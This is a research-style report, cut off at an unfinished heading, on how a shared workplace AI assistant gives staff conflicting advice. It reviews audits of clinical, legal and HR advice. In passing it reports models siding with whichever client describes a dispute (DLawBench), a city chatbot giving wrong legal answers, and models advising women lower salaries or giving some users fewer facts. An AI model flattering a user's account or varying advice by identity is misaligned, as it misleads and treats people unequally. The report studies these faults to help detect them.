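# Detecting inconsistent AI advice across the users of one organization's assistant

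## What conflicting advice from one assistant looks like

A shared assistant is an AI assistant that an organization provides to many of its staff, with the same instructions and documents for everyone. Staff ask it questions about leave, expenses, contracts, regulations or patients that they might once have taken to the personnel office, the legal department or a manual. Two people who ask about the same problem can still get opposite answers. Each sees only their own conversation, so neither has reason to suspect a conflict, and the organization will probably not learn of it unless someone compares the answers.

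At a hypothetical company with 8,000 staff, a sales manager asks the company's assistant in December whether an employee on probation may carry unused leave into the new year. The assistant answers yes, up to five days, with the manager's approval. The same week, a logistics manager asks about another employee on probation, and the assistant answers no, because unused leave lapses on December 31 during probation. Both employees started in September, in the same country and on the same type of contract. Both answers are clearly written and cite a company document. The sales manager approves the carry-over, the logistics manager refuses it, and nobody complains.

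The company is invented, but New York City had a similar real case. In 2023 the city launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions about local rules. A tenant attorney asked it whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if a landlord does not make repairs, and it answered with a flat no. Reporters then asked the question twice, in exactly the same words, and both answers differed drastically from the one the attorney got, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). They suspected that the city was changing the bot at the time. Outsiders could compare the bot's answers because it served the public rather than staff.

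### What reaches the model with each question

The two managers share an assistant, but the model rarely receives the same input from both. Software adds a good deal of text to each question before the model processes it, and much of that text depends on who is asking.

Colleagues may not all be using the same model, the part of the assistant that generates the answer. Microsoft (2025) announced that it was adding Anthropic's models to OpenAI's in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *MC1192003* (2025), describes a selector that lets users choose an automatic mode, a quick response or longer reasoning. The choice persists from chat to chat, so the sales manager may have picked the quick mode months ago and forgotten.

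The common instructions come next, and the organization or its supplier writes them once for all users. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instructions for an assistant that Bloomberg, the financial data company, piloted with 55 of its staff. Under these instructions, the model must answer only from the documents supplied with the question, and reply that it has insufficient information when those documents do not settle the matter.

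Before answering, the assistant searches the organization's documents and adds passages to its input, a step called retrieval. Bloomberg's pilot searched wikis, policy manuals, knowledge-base articles and product documentation and passed the top results to the model. The results depend on the query. If one manager asks about "carrying over leave" and another about "probation entitlements", the search may return different pages of the handbook, or the handbook for one and an old wiki entry for the other.

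User permissions narrow the search further. The only organizational data Copilot draws on is the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user may open, according to Microsoft's description of its architecture. Users can also turn off Copilot's access to this data, as Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* explains, and they can get outdated answers by pointing Copilot at an earlier version of a file. If the personnel office emailed last year's leave rules to the sales team, Copilot may use that email to answer the sales manager but cannot use it to answer the logistics manager.

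Many assistants also have a memory, which is text about a user that persists between conversations. Copilot's memory is on by default. Microsoft says it contains saved memories, details from the user's chat history and the user's standing instructions, and that Copilot can use inferences from earlier conversations when responding in later ones.

The last factor is the conversation, including everything the user typed before the question. Small differences in wording can change the response, and the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes several such cases. In one, auditors asked MyCity for a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old" and got nothing informative. When they changed the phrase to "5 year old kid", they got a detailed response.

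Even identically worded questions can get different answers, because models usually generate text partly at random. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models 270 digital security questions from real users, ten times each. Every model was inconsistent on some questions, ranging from 7 for the most consistent model to 28 for the least. The test was lenient, because a question passed if the average agreement score across all 45 pairs of its answers exceeded 0.5, even if some pairs contradicted each other.

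Users may not expect this. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of 20 participants, reports that they commonly believed Copilot would give the same response to the same question later if its sources had not changed. A manager who believes this has little reason to ask the same question again.

### Like cases, conflicts and warranted differences

A good adviser would give different answers in some cases, so an audit needs a way to tell these differences from faults. A material fact is one that ought to change the advice in a case, such as jurisdiction, contract type or, in medicine, kidney function. Like cases agree on every material fact, whoever asks and however they word the question. A material conflict is a pair of answers to like cases that nobody could follow together, or that would lead to different treatment of someone. A warranted difference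 between two answers is one that a material fact explains.

The two questions about leave describe relevantly similar cases, but the answers conflict. A different answer might have been warranted if the logistics employee worked in a country with a different law on annual leave, but the managers' departments, seniority and writing style don't justify one. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) make a similar distinction in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They accept that medical guidance should vary with a patient's age or pregnancy, but hold that new employees should always receive the same explanation of company policy. Real cases are often harder to sort, and the organization has to decide which facts count before it compares answers.

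Two answers can also conflict without a direct yes-or-no contradiction. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compares two answers that Google may show side by side for searches about baby care and pregnancy, an AI-written summary and an extract from a web page. Of the 322 searches that brought up both, 32.3% produced an inconsistent pair. Yes-or-no contradictions made up only 1.8% of all pairs, while 18.7% had mismatched numbers and 11.8% had other problematic mismatches. The two answers come from different features of a search engine, so the overall rate does not carry over to a staff assistant, but the mix of conflict types is still instructive. An auditor who searched the company's log only for yes-or-no contradictions would miss cases where one answer gives five days and another gives ten, or where an answer omits the need for approval.

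### Inconsistency and error

Two answers can agree and both be wrong. In 2024 The Markup and the news site Quartz each asked MyCity whether a boss can take a cut of workers' tips, and it told both yes, although New York prohibits it. When they asked whether landlords must accept tenants on rental assistance, it told The Markup no and Quartz yes. Comparing the two newsrooms' answers would have revealed the error about rental assistance but not the one about tips.

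Kim and colleagues measured quality and consistency separately and found that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, answered 97.4% of the questions consistently, more than any other model, but had the lowest average quality, 6.71 out of 10. Anthropic's Claude 4.7 averaged 8.47 for quality but was consistent on only 92.2% of the questions. An organization that chose a model for consistency alone could therefore get worse advice.

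Conflicts are still useful evidence of error. If a question has only one right answer, at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, and an auditor can tell this without knowing which. This matters because no company has a reference answer for everything its staff might ask.

Other conflicts involve no error. If the leave policy makes carry-over discretionary, both managers received defensible advice, but one employee loses days that the other keeps. Two answers can also look different and agree in substance. For example, "Up to five days, with your approval" does not conflict with a three-paragraph explanation that ends in the same rule.

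### Why ordinary quality checks miss conflicts

Reviewers usually check the quality of one conversation at a time. Whether they open the sales manager's conversation or the logistics manager's, they find a clear answer with a citation. The same thing happened when Kim and colleagues tested Claude 4.7 by asking whether HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, makes a site safe. According to one answer, HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the domain, but according to another, it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or above for quality.

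User ratings do not help much either. When Bloomberg later ran its assistant for more than 200 staff over five months, Kabra and colleagues tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and users' relevance ratings for its responses. These measure a single answer reasonably well, but a manager can rate only the answer they received, and a manager who got the yes they hoped for is unlikely to vote it down. Ratings also tend to be sparse. MyCity users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 of them left a vote.

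An assistant's accuracy rate doesn't determine how often two users get conflicting answers. Suppose the company's assistant is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, two people who ask the same question will get conflicting answers with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. If the assistant is instead always wrong on one question in twenty and always right on the rest, they will never get conflicting answers.

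The city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which operates MyCity, relied on such figures. It put the bot's accuracy above 95%, which the New York City Comptroller's auditors disputed. They noted that the August 2025 production report recorded no inconsistent responses. The auditors had asked the bot twice where a restaurant may put out its trash. It first replied that it had no information on the subject, then gave a detailed answer.

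Averages can also hide differences between kinds of user. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests assistants with simulated users who have different conversational habits. On one set of 132 customer-service tasks, a model's success rate was 94.70% when the simulated users doubted themselves and 71.97% when they asked for reasons.

All these checks lack a second person who has seen the other answer. On a public forum, other members can challenge bad advice and refine it, whereas a conversation with an assistant normally has one reader. Conflicts between human advisers can go unnoticed for the same reason. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe a financial services firm whose customer accidentally submitted one application file to two of its offices. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer took the business to a competitor. Without that accident, the firm might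 never have known about the discrepancy. Managers' intuition is also a poor substitute for comparing answers. When Kahneman and two co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%. The true variation can be four to five times that, according to *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business.

### Who bears the cost

The employee in logistics loses leave that a colleague in the same position keeps, and can't know it. The harm is worse if one group gets most of the unfavorable answers. MyCity's responses varied with syntax and word choice, so the city's auditors warned that people with learning disabilities or who speak English as a second language might suffer disproportionately.

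The managers are also exposed, because each acted on the advice in good faith. If payroll later reverses the carry-over, the sales manager has to withdraw a promise. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar scenario at an imaginary bank. A customer follows an assistant's guidance on a mortgage, and the underwriters later call the product unsuitable. The bank struggles to find out which version of the assistant was running and who had approved it, because the records are scattered across configuration files, logs and email threads.

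The organization risks legal liability. Prabhune and colleagues cite a tribunal in British Columbia that held a company liable for a chatbot's misstatement. That case involved a wrong answer rather than conflicting answers, but a conflict would give a claimant evidence that the organization had advised someone else differently. The organization also risks losing the tool. New York's new mayor called MyCity's chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by February 4, 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

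### The order of the work

An organization that wants to find its own conflicts must first define like cases, because without a list of material facts it cannot tell a conflict from a warranted difference. Auditors can then put the leave question to the assistant through several accounts and check whether the answers agree. Planted questions like this cover only what the auditors thought to ask, so the organization next needs records of real conversations, within the limits that law and staff privacy set. It can then compare logged answers to like cases and estimate how often conflicts occur across all 8,000 staff. For each serious conflict, it traces the cause, which may be an outdated document, a user's permissions, the wording of a question or chance. Finally, it corrects both the assistant and the decisions that people have already made on its advice, including the refusal in logistics.

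## Evidence from clinical advice

Patients with the same illness have long received different care depending on which clinician they saw. Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) note that AI seemed like a remedy because an algorithm would give the same answer every time. In tests on clinical cases, some language models are nearly that consistent on some questions, while others reverse their advice on the same patient.

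The tests differ in what they change between answers. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models defines repeatability as agreement under identical conditions, and reproducibility as agreement under conditions that differ in a specified way, such as a different user. A study can vary the run alone, by repeating an identical question, or it can vary the wording, the patient or the user. When two doctors ask a hospital's shared assistant about the same patient, the run and the user differ, and usually the wording does too.

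### Asking the identical question again

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's advice changes when it is given the same case again. They wrote four short hospital cases, each ending in a yes-or-no question, for which guidelines give limited direction and doctors are known to differ. They put each case to six models five times, in fresh sessions with no memory of earlier ones, for a total of 120 answers.

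One case concerns a 58-year-old man with coronary artery disease and stage 3 chronic kidney disease who is in hospital because his heart failure has worsened. He has been anemic throughout his stay, with a hemoglobin level between 7 and 7.5, and on day six it is 6.9. The question is whether he should have a transfusion that day. His level is below 7, a common guideline threshold for transfusion, but the extra fluid could overload his failing heart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet advised against transfusion three times and for it twice, while Grok 3 advised for it three times and against it twice.

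The other cases were about whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer, whether to discharge a patient whose kidney readings had risen slightly, and whether to "bridge" a patient with a short-acting blood thinner before a procedure. The table gives each model's majority answer and the split among its five runs, calculated from the consistency scores that Landon and colleagues report.

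| Model | Transfuse? | Restart blood thinner? | Discharge today? | Bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No, 4–1 | Yes, 4–1 | Yes, 5–0 | No, 5–0 |
| GPT-o1 | Yes, 5–0 | No, 3–2 | No, 5–0 | No, 5–0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No, 3–2 | No, 5–0 | No, 4–1 | No, 5–0 |
| Grok 3 | Yes, 3–2 | No, 3–2 | Yes, 4–1 | Yes, 3–2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes, 4–1 | Yes, 4–1 | No, 5–0 | No, 3–2 |
| OpenEvidence | Yes, 5–0 | Yes, 5–0 | Yes, 5–0 | No, 5–0 |

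OpenEvidence, a product trained on biomedical literature, never changed its recommendation, but every other model did in at least one case. In half of the 24 combinations of model and case, all five answers agreed. Pairing the five answers within each combination gives 240 pairs, of which 60 conflict, so two doctors who each asked the same model the same question once would have received opposite advice about a quarter of the time.

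That figure doesn't carry over to ordinary questions, because Landon and colleagues chose cases on which doctors disagree. They also counted "I would lean toward" the same as "I would definitely", so some of the reversals may be between two hesitant answers. They ran their tests in March and April 2025, and newer models have since superseded the versions they used. Landon and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of the patient might have made the answers more consistent.

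*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and much fuller case descriptions. It drew on 107 real cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer that specialists at a South Korean hospital had discussed at a joint treatment conference.

Jo and colleagues gave each model the scan reports, biopsy results and blood tests for each case and asked it to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, surveillance and further evaluation. They submitted each case four times, in new sessions with memory turned off. The later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of repeats for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o.

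Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Jo and colleagues classed each plan by its first treatment, so "chemotherapy, then surgery" and "surgery" counted as different. They also used the public apps, and the ChatGPT app sends some GPT-5.2 questions to a quicker variant and others to a slower one without telling the user. Still, a doctor who asks once sees only one of the answers the model might give. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first answer matched the specialists' decision in 48.6% of cases, while its most frequent answer matched in 66.3% of the cases where there was a most frequent answer. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) concludes more generally that a single run can show whether a clinical agent was right, but not whether it is consistent.

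### Stable answers, and whether judgment calls explain the rest

Other studies found much steadier advice. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) asked several models to choose between open surgery and a catheter procedure for 80 real patients with a narrowed heart valve, ten times per patient. They describe GPT-4 and PaLM 2 as giving the same recommendation every time, while some other models contradicted themselves. Reliability generally improved when doctors' short case summaries replaced the original medical reports. With the original reports, every model agreed poorly with the hospital's heart team, and most recommended the catheter procedure too often.

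Published studies of cancer cases vary widely in how consistent they find AI advice. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* cites one study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across repeats, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 100% consistent on head and neck cancers.

A natural explanation is that models are stable on settled questions and waver on judgment calls. Three studies offer some support:

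- In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, five models repeated their results well across two rounds, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95. The two least stable models were steady on rule-based errors, such as the wrong dosage form, and less so on drug interactions.
- *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* reports repeated requests for opinions on medical liability. The conclusion changed in 5 of 27 groups of requests, and four of the five concerned the most complex cases.
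- *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) found Gemini 2.5 Flash more consistent where clinical constraints were clearer.

The most direct test found no link between how much a model's answers vary and how much physicians disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. They put each dilemma to 12 models ten times and to 25 physicians once. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet 11 of the 12 models chose the same option all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas, and a typical model chose the same option at least nine times in 82% of them. The correlation between how much a model's answers varied and how much the physicians disagreed averaged −0.005,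 effectively zero.

Landon and colleagues' results don't fit the explanation neatly either. The six models split evenly on the discharge question, but four of them gave the same answer every time. Only two did so on the transfusion question, even though it has a numerical threshold. A model can evidently be consistent on a question that divides doctors.

The format of the question may matter as much as its difficulty. GPT-5.2 gave the same answer all ten times to at least three quarters of Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas, but any two of its answers to the same cancer case from Jo and colleagues agreed only 74.5% of the time. The dilemmas offered two options and stated the patient's wishes, while the cancer cases offered five options and went through an app that switches between variants. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences. An auditor therefore can't reliably find the questions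 on which the assistant contradicts itself by asking doctors which questions are contentious.

How a study measures agreement also affects what it finds. The exercise prescriptions had similarity scores of 0.879 to 0.939, where 1 means the same meaning, but prescriptions for the same patient could still differ in structure. *Examiner stratification reveals clinically relevant variability in large language model answers* likewise found that repeated answers to dental patients' questions kept their core meaning although the wording changed.

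An assistant's consistency should be compared with that of human advisers, who may be less consistent. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings varied less than physicians' in every scenario. For one patient with a long appointment, the median standard deviation was 0.40 for the models and 0.77 for the physicians. But consistency also has a drawback. Chandak and colleagues point out that a hospital using one model would apply that model's values to every patient, whereas a group of doctors would have offered a range of values.

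### Changing the wording

Chandak and colleagues also tested three models on reworded versions of their dilemmas. Rerunning the original text changed 3% of decisions. Rewording changed fewer than 9%, even when it replaced every word in the sentences that expressed the ethical conflict. Reversing the values in those sentences changed 23%. These models therefore responded more to substance than to phrasing, although phrasing still had some effect.

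A model can also give the same wrong answer however a question is worded. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on 200 medical exam questions, each asked in five prompt styles. Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option in all five styles on 77 of them (38.5%).

Colleagues often ask related questions rather than the same one. In March 2025, Böyük, Karahan Gün and colleagues asked three models 75 questions about a European guideline on high blood pressure (*A Multidimensional Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses*, 2026). Two cardiologists marked an answer inconsistent if its recommendation conflicted with the model's answer to a related question and nothing in the scenario explained the difference. They marked 53.3% of ChatGPT's answers inconsistent, 40.0% of DeepSeek's and 33.3% of Gemini's. Each model answered each question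 only once, so chance may account for part of these results.

### Changing the patient

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a patient's stated race and sex alter advice. They submitted 705 dental X-rays to three models under 12 conditions, for a total of 25,380 assessments. Ten conditions combined five racial or ethnic labels with two sexes. The eleventh listed both fields as "Not stated", and the twelfth omitted them. The age, symptoms and medical history never changed.

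Replacing "Not stated" with a race and sex changed the treatment plan in 2.0% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.0% for GPT-5.4. Some of these changes may have been random, because the audit never repeated an identical request to check. Saravi and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but this does not guarantee identical answers. Roeschl and colleagues used the same setting and still got opposite recommendations from GPT-3.5. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes tests of 14 commercial deployments, each a model accessed through a particular provider. On one set of 49 prompts, nine deployments produced different text from identical requests at least 48 times, though different text can still reach the same conclusion.

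The audit's controls suggest the same caution. Removing the demographic fields changed GPT-5.4's rating of how invasive the treatment should be for 78 of the 705 X-rays, or 11%. Filling them in changed the rating in 8.2% of comparisons. The other two models show the same pattern at lower rates. Saravi and colleagues did isolate systematic effects of particular labels. For example, GPT-5.4 favored more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients. But the largest shift on any rating scale was less than 6% of one step.

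This audit varied the patient's demographics but not the clinician asking. Two dentists discussing one patient would normally give the same race and sex, so the 2.0% to 9.0% range does not estimate how often they would get conflicting plans. Comparing the two controls comes closer to their situation, because one dentist may use a form with empty demographic fields while another types a question without them. The choice of model mattered far more. With the fields marked "Not stated", Gemini recommended extraction for 89.8% of the X-rays, while Claude recommended root canal or similar treatment for 97.3%. Colleagues who can each choose a model could easily receive opposite plans.

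### Changing the user

Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, come closest to testing identity cues from the person asking. They asked six models four questions about quitting smoking, each time with a sentence introducing the user. The 12 personas ranged from a 16-year-old student to a 68-year-old retired pharmacist, and described themselves as novice, informed or expert. They asked each question five times per persona in each of two rounds, the second under special instructions, and collected 2,880 answers in total.

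Every model named prescription medicines for quitting smoking less often to teenagers, by 32 to 67 percentage points compared with the age group that was told about them most often. Five of the six models also gave experts fewer facts than they gave novices. Out of seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms and nicotine replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices an average of 4.17 and experts 2.74. It gave two to a 40-year-old lung specialist who asked how to quit. The model may have left out the basics because an expert would already know them, but the personas also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise alone may not explain the gap.

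The second round tested a "factual floor", an instruction to give every user the same core medical facts where relevant while freely adapting tone and vocabulary. Under this instruction, models were to name the medicines regardless of the user's apparent age, with an exception for pregnancy. The table shows how often each model named prescription medicines across all four questions, and its average number of facts on the three questions not about pregnancy.

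| Model | Teenagers, before → after | Age 40, before → after | Facts out of 7, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% → 100% | 78% → 97% | 4.10 → 4.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% → 97% | 97% → 95% | 3.71 → 5.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% → 93% | 90% → 93% | 5.01 → 5.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% → 87% | 65% → 87% | 4.41 → 5.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% → 83% | 88% → 83% | 4.86 → 6.05 |
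| Grok 4.3 | 55% → 75% | 98% → 75% | 6.14 → 5.53 |

The age gap almost closed in every model, but the gap between experts and novices narrowed in only three of the five models that had one. Grok 4.3 gave fewer facts with the instruction than without it. Part of this decline was intended, because it largely stopped mentioning quitting "cold turkey" and dropped the medicines from most answers about pregnancy, which explains most of the fall among 40-year-olds. However, its answers also shrank to about half their length, and the share that mentioned health risks fell from 83% to 63%, although the instruction required that information. An organization that adds such an instruction therefore has to check what else changes.

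Giving minors the same answers as adults would also be wrong. US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents, and the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national guidance, finds too little evidence to recommend for or against treating them. Age is therefore a material fact, and some of the original gap was warranted. Age doesn't justify leaving the medicines out, since an answer can name one and explain why it is not a first choice at 16. Yousefi and colleagues' software searched for drug names and could not distinguish a recommendation from a warning. They conclude that a proper factual floor would take age into account.

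In the test, the user was also the patient. A hospital pharmacist normally asks about someone else, and it remains untested whether the pharmacist would get fewer facts in that case by mentioning the job.

### Clinicians using the same assistant

Hospitals have begun to publish data on the assistants their staff use, such as how often clinicians use them and for which tasks. None of the 2026 studies identified here compares the answers that different clinicians received about similar cases.

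Two smaller studies compared chatbot advice given to different people or accounts. In *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source*, two people each entered the same 40 invented cases of shoulder dislocation into ChatGPT, and the treatment plans agreed in 28. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Physician-Generated Acupuncture Treatment Protocols* reports on 14 cases submitted twice from different accounts. In English, ChatGPT recommended an average of 10.71 acupuncture points in the first round and 12.93 in the second, with an average of 7.71 appearing in both. Neither result shows that the change of person or account caused the disagreement, because asking twice from one account might have produced as much.

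Real clinicians would add variation that these tests leave out. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* reports that physicians working through the same clinical cases gave the chatbot different amounts of information and phrased their requests differently, and that individual physicians changed their approach from case to case. If one doctor mentions a shared patient's kidney disease and another leaves it out, the assistant may give each a reasonable answer to the case as described, but the two answers may conflict.

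## Evidence from legal, compliance and HR advice

Statutes and handbooks clearly answer some legal and personnel questions, but not all of them have an agreed answer. Researchers who repeated identical questions mostly chose difficult legal ones. Tests of workplace advice usually vary who is asking, and tests of advice on company policy count wrong answers rather than conflicting ones.

### Hard legal questions, asked twenty times

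In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models to pick the winner in 500 disputes, 20 times each. To get difficult questions, they used decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each party. They told it to make both arguments equally strong and give no hint of who had won. It also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training.

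Each model received the same text every time, with the temperature set to zero. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner. This standard is strict, so two users who each ask once will get opposite answers less often than the share of unstable questions suggests. For an unstable question, the share of answer pairs that conflict ranges from 10%, when the answers split 19 to 1, to 53%, when they split evenly. The third column of the table uses these limits to estimate how often two users would get opposite answers across all 500 questions.

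| Model | Unstable questions | Two users in conflict (estimate) | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 1–6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4–23% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 5–27% | 46.4% |

For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, answers to a disproportionate number of the unstable questions were just short of unanimous, so the two models' true figures are probably toward the lower end.

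A legal expert then read pairs of opposed answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, so a reviewer who saw only one answer from a pair would have had no reason to object. The model had weighed the arguments differently in each answer. One dispute was over whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than the state's interest required. The models found that it did not in the answers that upheld the restriction, and that it did in the others.

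The models also gave unstable answers to different questions. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, about twice as many as chance would produce if the models were unrelated. An organization that lists its assistant's unstable questions will therefore need a new list when it changes the model.

These rates should not be applied to ordinary staff questions, such as whether unused leave lapses during probation, because those are rarely as open to dispute as a case that divided an appeals court. The three models are also long out of date, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 500 questions on 2026 models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, and its answers were unstable on 14.

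### Newer models and written rules

Newer models are not always more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had models judge pairs of chatbot answers repeatedly. On one test set, GPT-5.4's individual verdicts matched its majority verdict 96.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. On another, GPT-5.4 was more consistent, at 96.6% compared with 93.9%. Judging chatbot answers is different from giving legal advice, but an article in the National Law Review reports that models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were less consistent on legal tasks than lawyers might expect.

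Some newer models respond to details that older ones ignored. *Judge AI* (2026) reran an experiment on judicial decisions that had found no sympathy effect, which is a tendency to decide differently when a party seems more sympathetic. In the rerun, about half of the models that could take in the full case materials showed the effect. A manager who mentions that an employee is caring for a sick parent might therefore get a more lenient answer than a colleague who leaves it out, even if the policy makes no allowance for caregiving.

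Written rules may make decisions much more stable. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite decided whether to approve or remove 100 contested items under a set of rules, 1,000 times each. At a temperature of 0.1 it never changed a decision, although its reasoning was moderately or highly unstable in half of the cases. An auditor who compared explanations rather than decisions would therefore find conflicts that don't affect the outcome. This task resembles applying a company's leave policy more than deciding a split appeal does, but the model received identical input each time, and two colleagues seldom give an assistant identical input. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal language could change with the format of the question.

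Colleagues may also be on opposite sides of a dispute. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation over several turns, found that models can adopt a client's account of a dispute and then build legal support for it. The test did not give both parties' versions to the same model, but an assistant that behaves this way could tell both a manager and an employee asking about the same grievance that they are in the right. An auditor might not recognize that the two conversations concern the same case, because the manager and the employee would describe it differently.

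### Identity cues in earlier conversation

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether a model's answer depends on how the user has written earlier in the conversation. They used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics were on record. They added the same set of new questions to the end of each conversation, so that the model received one person's writing followed by a question worded the same way for everyone.

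The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. One question was whether an employer in Austin, Texas, may fire the user for taking medical leave. The models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, had to answer the salary questions with a single figure and the others with yes or no.

Kearney and colleagues measure sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a group's answers differ significantly from those of a reference group, such as women's from men's. Bias is a difference that runs in the same direction across all the questions in an application. A model that favors women on half of the legal questions and men on the other half could be highly sensitive but show no bias. An organization looking for conflicting advice needs both measures, because an employee who gets a wrong answer isn't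 helped by an opposite error elsewhere.

In some applications, the models' responses differed between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability that the model would say yes. With thousands of conversations, even a small shift in that probability can be statistically significant, so a difference on half of the questions does not mean that half of the users got conflicting answers. About 5% of questions would show a significant difference by chance. The researchers also paired each legal question with the US location that made the model least certain, which leaves more room for identity cues to affect the answer.

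The consistent biases were smaller, at least for pay. Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same job offer and qualifications, but the largest average gap for ethnicity or gender was just over $400 a year. Llama 3 recommended slightly higher salaries to women than to men. On legal questions, it was more likely to give women and non-binary users an answer that favored them over their opponent. The two models' legal biases tended to run in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.52), so replacing one model with the other could change which groups benefit. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits, although gender does not affect eligibility.

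A shared assistant receives the same kind of cue if it has a memory or if staff use it in long conversations. The size of the effect in such an assistant is less certain. In the study, the earlier conversations differed in subject as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity outright. The models also had no policy documents to answer from. A handbook passage that settles the question might reduce the influence of such cues, but Kearney and colleagues did not test this.

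### Advice on pay

Stating gender more directly produced larger gaps. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models 80,000 times to advise a job candidate on negotiating an offer. The candidates had the same qualifications and experience, and only first names and pronouns indicated their gender. Every model recommended a higher target salary for men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

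For Llama, this reverses the direction Kearney and colleagues found. A name and a pronoun identify gender much more clearly than writing style does, but the questions and the versions of Llama also differed, so the cause is uncertain. An organization can't assume that a bias it finds with one kind of identity cue will appear with another, or be in the same direction.

The gaps between men's and women's figures were 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the recommendations are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen man's figure would exceed a randomly chosen woman's 54% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Two colleagues who compared notes could easily miss this pattern, and an auditor would need many pairs to detect it.

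The models also suggested different priorities to men and women, though none of the suggestions is unreasonable on its own. When they ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate, they placed remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation assistance higher for men. In an earlier set of 6,000 open-ended requests, 80% of mentions of childcare support appeared in advice to women.

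Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has expressed no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. This answers the defense that the models predict real preferences, since women may on average value flexibility more. The argument is persuasive for an organization's own assistant, because a first name, unlike a stated wish to work from home, is not a material fact in a negotiation.

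Born and colleagues note that candidates cannot compare the advice they receive. An employer that supplies the assistant, however, may have both conversations in its log. The assistant might also retrieve the company's pay bands. This would probably narrow the salary gap, but it would not determine which terms the assistant tells people to negotiate.

### Advice on conduct at work

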